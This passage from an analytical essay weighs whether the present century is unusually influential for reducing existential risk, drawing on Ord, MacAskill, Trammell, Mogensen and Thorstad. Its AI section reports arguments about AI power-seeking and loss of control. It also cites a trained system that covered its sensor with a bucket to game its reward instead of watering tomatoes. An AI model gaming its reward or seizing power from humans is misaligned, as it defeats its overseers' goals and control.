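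Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is another reason to work early, an argument Ord credits to Cotton-Barratt. If a danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so an extra unit of work will make more difference. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive in 10 years, after 10 units of work, or in 40 years, after 100 units, and that the value of an extra unit is one divided by the work already done. A unit of work done now helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.055. A unit held back until the early date has passed helps only in the later case, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005. To match the value of acting now, a donor who waits would need eleven times as many units, but 40 years of growth at 5% would give only about seven times as many.

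When Ord wrote this essay, he expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, and thought the 22nd century might well carry more existential risk than the 21st. Both beliefs are reasons to save or build capacity rather than do direct work. A reader who thinks the greatest danger is five years away could accept his reasoning and conclude that direct work is better.

### Leaving the early dangers to others

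What a patient donor should do also depends on how others spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models people who fund the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient people do all the spending at first and the patient ones take over later. In 2020, Trammell applied similar reasoning to COVID-19 and thought that patient donors should probably not spend on it, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments would pay to limit it anyway.

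A risk of extinction this century gives people alive now a selfish reason to reduce it, so a patient donor might leave that work to them and save for dangers that only later generations will face. But impatient people may spend far too little, and if they fail to prevent extinction, the donor's savings are useless. The longer the donor waits, the more the plan depends on humanity surviving. Trammell thinks a fund meant to raise human consumption in general might have to grow for about a thousand years before it should start spending. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have an 11% chance of lasting that long.

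No fund is certain to last for millions of years, so a donor needs to compare the present only with periods that the money could reach. Trammell suggests that for spending now to be better than saving, this century has to be the most important of roughly the next ten, not of all time. *Some initial thoughts* similarly gives a one in 50 chance, before considering any evidence, that now is the right time to spend, if the right time is a single 20-year stretch of the next thousand years. Good evidence of a passing danger could reasonably persuade a donor who starts from those odds that the time is now.

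### Mogensen's criticism

Early spending serves a purpose in all these examples because nobody knows whether humanity will survive. The hypothesis MacAskill sets out to test is that people today are among the most influential ever, "out of a truly astronomical number of people who will ever live". A number that large is possible only if humanity lasts for a very long time, so the hypothesis leaves out the uncertainty about survival.

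Mogensen points out that, oddly, anybody who knew MacAskill's hypothesis was true would also know that humanity was not about to go extinct, so there would be "zero urgency" about reducing the risk this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite by the hinge of history, which for him is the period when survival is most in doubt and reducing the risk is therefore most urgent.

One reply is that people might know humanity will survive only because they know somebody will make the effort to prevent extinction, much as a patient may expect to recover because they intend to take their medicine. The effort would still be necessary. But the hypothesis wouldn't help people decide how much effort to make, because that depends on how likely extinction would be without any.

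MacAskill partly anticipates the problem. He thinks Parfit would accept that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, people today are among the most influential of the trillions upon trillions who will ever live. This claim no longer assumes survival, but a donor also has to consider the futures in which civilisation does not survive, since those are the ones that spending might change.

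Mogensen suggests a simple repair, which is to claim that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, rather than the actual number. If there is a 90% chance of extinction this century and a 10% chance that a trillion trillion people will follow, the expected number is still a hundred billion trillion. Someone can then believe both that the future may be vast and that reducing extinction risk is urgent.

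The repair greatly weakens MacAskill's argument that the hypothesis starts with a tiny probability. That argument treats each of us as a random draw from everyone alive now or in the future. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the starting probability that we are among the million most influential people is at least one in 77,000, whereas MacAskill puts it at one in a million trillion.

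## Past and present periods compared

A starting probability does not reflect what people in a particular period knew or could do. The table gives rough judgements of five cases that differ in these respects. They show that a period's influence is only loosely related to its level of risk.

| Period | Extinction risk | How much of it people could remove | How long the benefit could last |
|---|---|---|---|
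| **Europe in 1600** | At most about 1 in 2,000 per century | Almost none | Possibly centuries, for a change in values |
| **Cuban missile crisis, 1962** | Perhaps 1 in 500 over 13 days (a guess) | Much for a few leaders, little for anybody else | Until the next crisis, unless relations improved |
| **Asteroid surveys since the 1990s** | At most about 1 in a million per century | Perhaps half (a guess), at modest cost | As long as astronomers keep watching |
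| **Lock-in at low extinction risk** | Low by assumption | Little, but values and power are open to change | Possibly as long as civilisation lasts |
| **The present century** | Typical estimates from 1% to 25%, with different definitions | Unknown, with estimates millions of times apart | Depends on later risk |

### Europe in 1600

Nobody in 1600 had technology that could wipe out humanity, so the risk of extinction came almost entirely from nature. Humanity's long survival limits how high natural risk can be, even from dangers that nobody has discovered. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord concludes that this risk is below about one in 2,000 per century, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. His own estimate is one in 10,000.

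People at the time could do nothing about even this small risk. MacAskill points out that they did not know about asteroid collisions or supervolcanic eruptions, and could not have prevented them even if they had. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that the sun went round the Earth, and had no way of knowing how long humanity's future might be.

The one possible exception MacAskill allows is that people could have shaped the values of their time, perhaps through religious institutions that would preserve them. The change could have been small, since making every later century 0.01% better would have done about as much good as removing the whole natural risk of one in 10,000, however long the future turned out to be.

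A donor in 1600 would have struggled to know which changes in values would be improvements. Educated Europeans generally thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian men, and they accepted slavery and torture. Suppose the donor was 55% likely to promote values we would call better and 45% likely to promote values we would call equally far worse. The expected good would be a tenth of what it would be if the donor were certain to promote the better values. Many of the values MacAskill lists have also lost support since then, which suggests that the donor could not have counted on a change lasting.

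MacAskill compares the present with 1600 to argue that influence will keep rising. People today can do more good with the same resources than people in 1600 could, mainly because they have better scientific and moral knowledge. Knowledge will probably continue to grow, so later people should be able to do even more good. He thinks influence has also risen since 1920 and since 1970, though less clearly.

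Growing danger also contributed to the rise. Nobody could reduce the risk from engineered pandemics before anyone could engineer a pathogen. If existential risk was one in 10,000 in 1600 and is one in six now, the most risk that people can remove has risen about 1,700-fold.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger of nuclear war was acute, but the danger of extinction was much smaller and is still disputed. Parfit said in his 2015 talk that nuclear war was "probably" not one of the ways in which human history might soon end. Ord is less dismissive and puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over a hundred years.

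Nobody knows the true odds in 1962, so these figures are guesses. If the chance of full-scale war was 20%, and such a war had a 1% chance of killing everybody, the risk of extinction was 0.2%, or one in 500. That is twice Ord's figure for a hundred years, in only 13 days. If the same danger had continued for a century, humanity would almost certainly have died out. Because the crisis ended quickly, it added only 0.2 percentage points to the century's risk.

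A few people could change those odds greatly. Suppose a presidential adviser could have reduced the chance of war from 20% to 15%. On the same guesses, this would have cut extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points. That would add three months to humanity's expected future if later extinction risk is 20% per century, or 50 years if it is 0.1% per century. Few others had such an opportunity, and Trammell doubts that donations could have helped much.

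Some people with great power over events held no high office. Wiblin and colleagues mention an American airman's account of a false alarm in 1962, in which a lieutenant refused to abort the launch of a nuclear missile. According to the airman, two of his own colleagues received orders to go to the launch site and shoot the lieutenant if he still refused. If the account is true, much may have depended on those two men, but nobody could have known in advance to send resources to them.

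People in 1962 also understood less about what nuclear war might do. MacAskill notes that scientists did not develop the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, until the 1980s. An altruist in 1962 had good reason to prevent a war, but less reason than later altruists to think it could cause extinction.

Preventing the war would have been very valuable even without any risk of extinction. Suppose it would have killed 500 million people who each had another forty years to live. Reducing its probability by five percentage points would have saved a billion years of life on average. With about three billion people alive at the time, preventing extinction would have added another 750 million years of life if later risk was 20% per century, and 150 billion if it was 0.1%. Most of the benefit would therefore have gone to people already alive,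 rather than to future people, unless later risk was low.

The weapons remained after the crisis, so the risk of nuclear war continued. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had found it so hard to communicate that they set up a direct link between their governments, which could also help in later crises. A donor who had supported research on such a link before 1962 might have had more influence than one who tried to help during the crisis.

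### Asteroid surveys

Large asteroids pose a far smaller risk than nuclear war did in 1962, but they are much easier to study. MacAskill puts the risk of a major collision at about one in a million per century. By 2020, astronomers had found all the near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 km and over 95% of those wider than 1 km. MacAskill doubts that even a major impact would kill everyone, since many mammals survived the one that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous and live in many environments.

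Finding an asteroid changes the estimated risk of a collision but not the asteroid's course. Before astronomers surveyed the sky for asteroids, people had to allow for the possibility that an unknown one would hit Earth soon. If astronomers track all the largest asteroids and find none on a collision course, the estimated risk from them falls almost to zero. In the rare case where one is heading for Earth, the estimate rises sharply, and people have time to respond.

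An asteroid survey reduces extinction risk only in the rare case that a major impact is coming. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of a major impact this century, a 10% chance that the impact would kill everybody, and a 50% chance that an early warning would save them. A survey then lowers the chance of extinction by one in 20 million. The last two figures are guesses. MacAskill is more optimistic than Ord about deflecting a large asteroid, but even without deflection, a warning would give people time to store food or build shelters.

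This comparison assumes that the surveys cost $100 million, which is a round guess. If later risk is 20% per century, they add about 200,000 years of life on average, at $500 per year. If later risk is 0.1% per century, they add 40 million years, at $2.50 per year. Thorstad's figure for the best global health programmes is about $100 per year of life. Surveys could therefore be a very good use of money despite the tiny risk they address, but only if humanity is likely to survive its other dangers.

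Surveys are also useful when they find nothing. If governments would otherwise spend $10 billion on defence against an asteroid, a survey that finds none on course to hit Earth could free nearly all of that money for a more serious danger. This influence comes from reducing uncertainty about the level of risk.

Wiblin and colleagues report an estimate from Ord's book that a supervolcano is 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to threaten civilisation in the next century. But nobody can deflect an eruption. Extra work on the supervolcano risk offers better returns only if the fraction of that risk it removes is more than a hundredth of the fraction of the asteroid and comet risk that the same work would remove. Storing food might meet that condition, since it would help after either disaster, but the difference in risk alone does not show where extra work offers better returns.

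### Lock-in when extinction risk is low

Lock-in can make a period highly influential even when there is almost no chance of extinction. Suppose governments are writing a world constitution that nobody will be able to change later, and extinction risk is 0.1% per century. At that level of risk, a lasting 1% improvement is worth about ten centuries, so even a 10% chance of getting one into the constitution would be as valuable as eliminating this century's extinction risk.

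People have often believed that they were living at a highly influential time. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher and adviser who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China by conquest because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The Qin dynasty collapsed within two decades of unification, although emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912. MacAskill uses the speech to illustrate how easily people overrate the importance of their own time.

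*Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 Forethought paper by MacAskill and Assadi, argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It gives two main ways lock-in could happen. A government could assign AI systems to enforce a constitution, and these systems could keep exact copies of themselves and check that their goals had not changed. Alternatively, different groups could divide up space. If a group that controls a star system can defend it even against a much stronger attacker, the first division might last indefinitely.

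Earlier events could affect whether lock-in occurs. In one example, a dictator who is secure for only ten years uses that time to gain another twenty, during which he obtains AI that can preserve the regime permanently. MacAskill and Assadi base their estimate of the probability of lock-in on mechanisms like this one, not on a calculation, so the estimate is a judgement about an event that has never happened.

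Their target is a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. If *p* is the probability of survival after the action, and Δ*S* is the change the action makes to the value of survival, the earlier formula becomes

influence = *d* × *S* + *p* × Δ*S*.

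They call the first part the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. In their version, *d* covers every existential catastrophe, including those that people survive. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

One example shows how following Maxipok could do harm. Small terrorist groups have obtained weapons that could kill everybody, and a strong world government would reduce the resulting risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But the government would also be authoritarian and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If *S* is the value of the future when humanity survives without the government, the expected value of the future is 0.99*S* without the government and 0.95*S* with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because it removes the risk of extinction.

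The level of risk does matter in this example. If the government removed a 10% risk, the value of the future would rise from 0.9*S* to 0.95*S*, and creating the government would be the better choice. The example also assumes that the government reduces risk only this century. If it instead permanently lowered the total extinction risk from 1.1% to 0.1% per century, the expected future would grow from about 90 centuries to 999. Even with a 5% loss in each century, that future would be worth as much as 949 centuries without the loss.

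MacAskill and Assadi think the main defence of Maxipok is Dichotomy, their name for the claim that almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If so, improving the future mostly means moving it from the near-worthless group to the high-value one. They examine three arguments for Dichotomy.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. One reply is that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid arguments that could change their mind.

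Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so most futures in which humanity flourishes are about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi answer that there is probably no matching limit on how bad the future could be, since more suffering always seems to make things worse. Very bad futures would then vary greatly in value, and preventing extinction might even do harm on average. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, doubts that huge numbers of people would live lives not worth living if they could end them. That reply fails if somebody stops them, and the commenter grants that people might create suffering deliberately as a threat.

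The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times as valuable as ordinary ones, so any future without them is close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about the premise, but they think the conclusion fails if different groups share the universe's resources. If one group controls 30% of the resources and uses them in the best way, the future has about 30% of the greatest possible value, which is neither very high nor close to zero.

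A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the division of resources could instead be a reason to prioritize survival. If there are vast numbers of groups, the differences between them will average out, so the total value will be hard to change and the most important thing will be to survive until the division takes place. With only two or three groups, a small change in their shares could matter a lot. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many groups there will be.

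Other replies concern what Maxipok is for. Bostrom called it "a rule of thumb", and one commenter argues that critics therefore need to show that some other rule would work better, not just that Maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer. MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists should work on all "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest projects such as delaying the division of space or spreading power more widely, but do not estimate how much good a given sum would do if spent on any of them.

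The same commenter proposes a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures might leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes themselves, and Maxipok would already recommend preventing them. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. A period that might end in permanent tyranny has a high existential risk in Bostrom's broad sense, even if extinction is very unlikely. But the reply does not cover smaller losses, such as the 5% in the world government example.

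Maxipok may also be easier to put into practice. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. So a lot of value may be at stake in a lock-in while nobody can do much to improve the outcome.

The length of a lock-in is also uncertain. One commenter suggests that even an AI with fixed goals would keep learning, and that its concepts might change until the goals meant something different. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, the right rule is to maximise the chance that civilisation survives in some form. That rule would not favour work on making AI safe, because an AI that replaced humanity might carry on a civilisation of human origin.

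Forethought's *Better Futures* makes the related claim that there is more room to improve the expected value of the future if humanity survives this century than to improve the chance of survival. In an invented example, humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and a surviving civilisation can expect to achieve 30% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise the overall expected value from 27% to 30%. Leaving the chance of survival at 90% but raising the value a surviving civilisation can expect to 40% would raise the overall figure to 36%.

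But room for improvement, like a high level of risk, only sets an upper limit on the possible gain. It does not show how much a unit of resources can change.

### Estimates of risk in the present century

Ord's 2020 estimate of a one in six existential risk over roughly the next hundred years is still a common starting point. It includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He reached his 10% estimate for AI by combining a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

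According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, Ord also puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at about one in 30 and the risk from a group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology at one in 50. Together, these make up almost a third of his total risk estimate.

The most careful attempt to collect many opinions was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described by Clancy (2024) in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. It brought together about 170 people, half of them experts in relevant fields and half "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting events over short periods. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with people of their own type, debated them in mixed groups, and saw the arguments of other groups before giving final answers.

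*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion.

A newer survey, from February 2026, asked people about to attend a summit on existential security how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

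| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ord, 2020** | Extinction, permanent collapse or permanent dystopia | Next 100 years | 17% |
| **Superforecasters, 2022 (median)** | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% |
| **Experts, 2022 (median)** | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
| **Summit attendees, 2026 (median)** | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% |

These figures do not show that risk has risen since 2022, because the surveys asked different people about different outcomes. People who expect a disaster are more likely to attend a summit about preventing one, as a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* warns. The commenter adds that researchers who work on the present harms of AI probably did not attend. Comparisons also depend on how each source defines the outcome. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* calls Ord's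 estimate 16 times as high as the superforecasters', but it treats his estimate of existential risk as an estimate of extinction alone.

Individual estimates also vary enormously around the medians. According to the same forum discussion, among the tournament's experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about one in a million, while the 95th was 37%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey of AI experts whose answers for the next five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. A donor who might fund research into biological dangers would face a similar problem, since Clancy calculates that the experts' annual estimates of extinction from those dangers were about 140 times the superforecasters'.

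Some survey answers are inconsistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, another forum post, cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts expected machines to match humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. Ord writes that each of his risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly precise.

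Ranking the dangers introduces another bias. Suppose 20 threats each carry a true risk of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be too high, so the top-ranked threat will appear to carry a 1% risk. The largest estimates on any such list are therefore the most likely to be exaggerated, especially when there is little evidence to correct them.

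This concern applies most to AI, which accounts for about three fifths of Ord's total and received the highest extinction estimates in the tournament. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. It may be right about exact figures, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies some view of the risk.

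In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also questions a well-known argument behind the estimates, that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would try to take it from humans. He replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to support a prediction of catastrophe, its proponents must show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

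Thorstad accepts that training can give AI systems unintended goals. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he thinks such examples involve very simple systems and errors far smaller than a catastrophe would require. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

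That answer shows that the model could recognise an obviously terrible plan in conversation. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own for a long time. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to prove their conclusion, which could still be true. His objection also does not address some dangers that do not require an AI to try to seize control. Ord mentions a gradual transfer of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI.

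If these doubts led someone to lower the risk from AI from 10% to 1%, the total risk using Ord's other estimates would still be nearly 10%, assuming the risks are independent. AI makes a large difference to the total, but on his figures the present century would be far more dangerous than 1600 even with no risk from AI.

Whether the disagreement matters for influence depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth, and risk falls to 0.1% per century once the danger ends. If the danger lasts two centuries, the cut adds about 14 centuries to humanity's expected future at Ord's one in six, and one century at the superforecasters' 1%. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the cut adds 0.6 centuries at one in six and 0.8 at 1%. The lower estimate then implies slightly more influence, because humanity has a better chance of surviving the remaining dangers.

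### What it costs to reduce present risk

Published estimates of how much risk a given sum would remove are even less certain than estimates of the risk itself. Todd's is the most optimistic, with $100 billion reducing risk by one percentage point. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme would reduce it by about 0.03 percentage points if Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is right. Tarsney's estimate is deliberately low and applies to the next thousand years.

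The table converts all three to the effect of $1 billion and gives its value in additional human existence.

| Basis for the estimate | Risk removed by $1 billion | Value if later risk is 20% | Value if later risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Todd** | 0.01 percentage points | 18 days | 10 years |
| **Millett and Snyder-Beattie, with Ord's pandemic risk** | 0.00013 percentage points | 6 hours | 7 weeks |
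| **Tarsney** | 0.000000002 percentage points | 0.3 seconds | 1 minute |

The highest figure is five million times the lowest. By comparison, the median estimates of present risk differ by a factor of 25, and lowering later risk from 20% to 0.1% multiplies the value of survival by 200. With eight billion people alive, Todd's figure implies that risk reduction costs about $2.50 per year of life even if later risk is 20%, while Tarsney's implies that it costs more than $60,000 even if later risk is 0.1%.

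All three figures rest on judgement or on assumptions made to test an argument, not on measurement, because nobody can observe the probability of extinction before and after a grant. They also describe the average effects of large programmes, while a donor needs to know what the next million dollars would do.

Some reasons to think the present is influential don't depend on these costs or on high risk. MacAskill notes that humanity still lives on one planet, where anybody can communicate with almost anybody else instantly, and that its economy is tiny compared with a civilisation spread across the stars. A given amount of resources is therefore an unusually large share of the total. Technology is also advancing unusually fast, so people are more likely to come across an invention that determines the future.

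He doubts that these facts distinguish the present century from others. People might remain in the solar system for tens of thousands of years, and communication would still be easy, since light crosses even the full diameter of the asteroid belt in about an hour. Fast change also makes long-term plans less reliable, so people who care about the distant future lose one of their advantages.

Some ways of reducing present risk have longer-lasting effects than others. Ord puts the chance of creating a superhuman AI system this century at 50%, and the chance of then losing control of it at 20%. Halving either would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. But if people only postpone the system, their descendants may later face the same 20% chance of losing control. Postponement is as good as a safer design only if people use the extra time to make the eventual transition safer, or if they never build the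 system.
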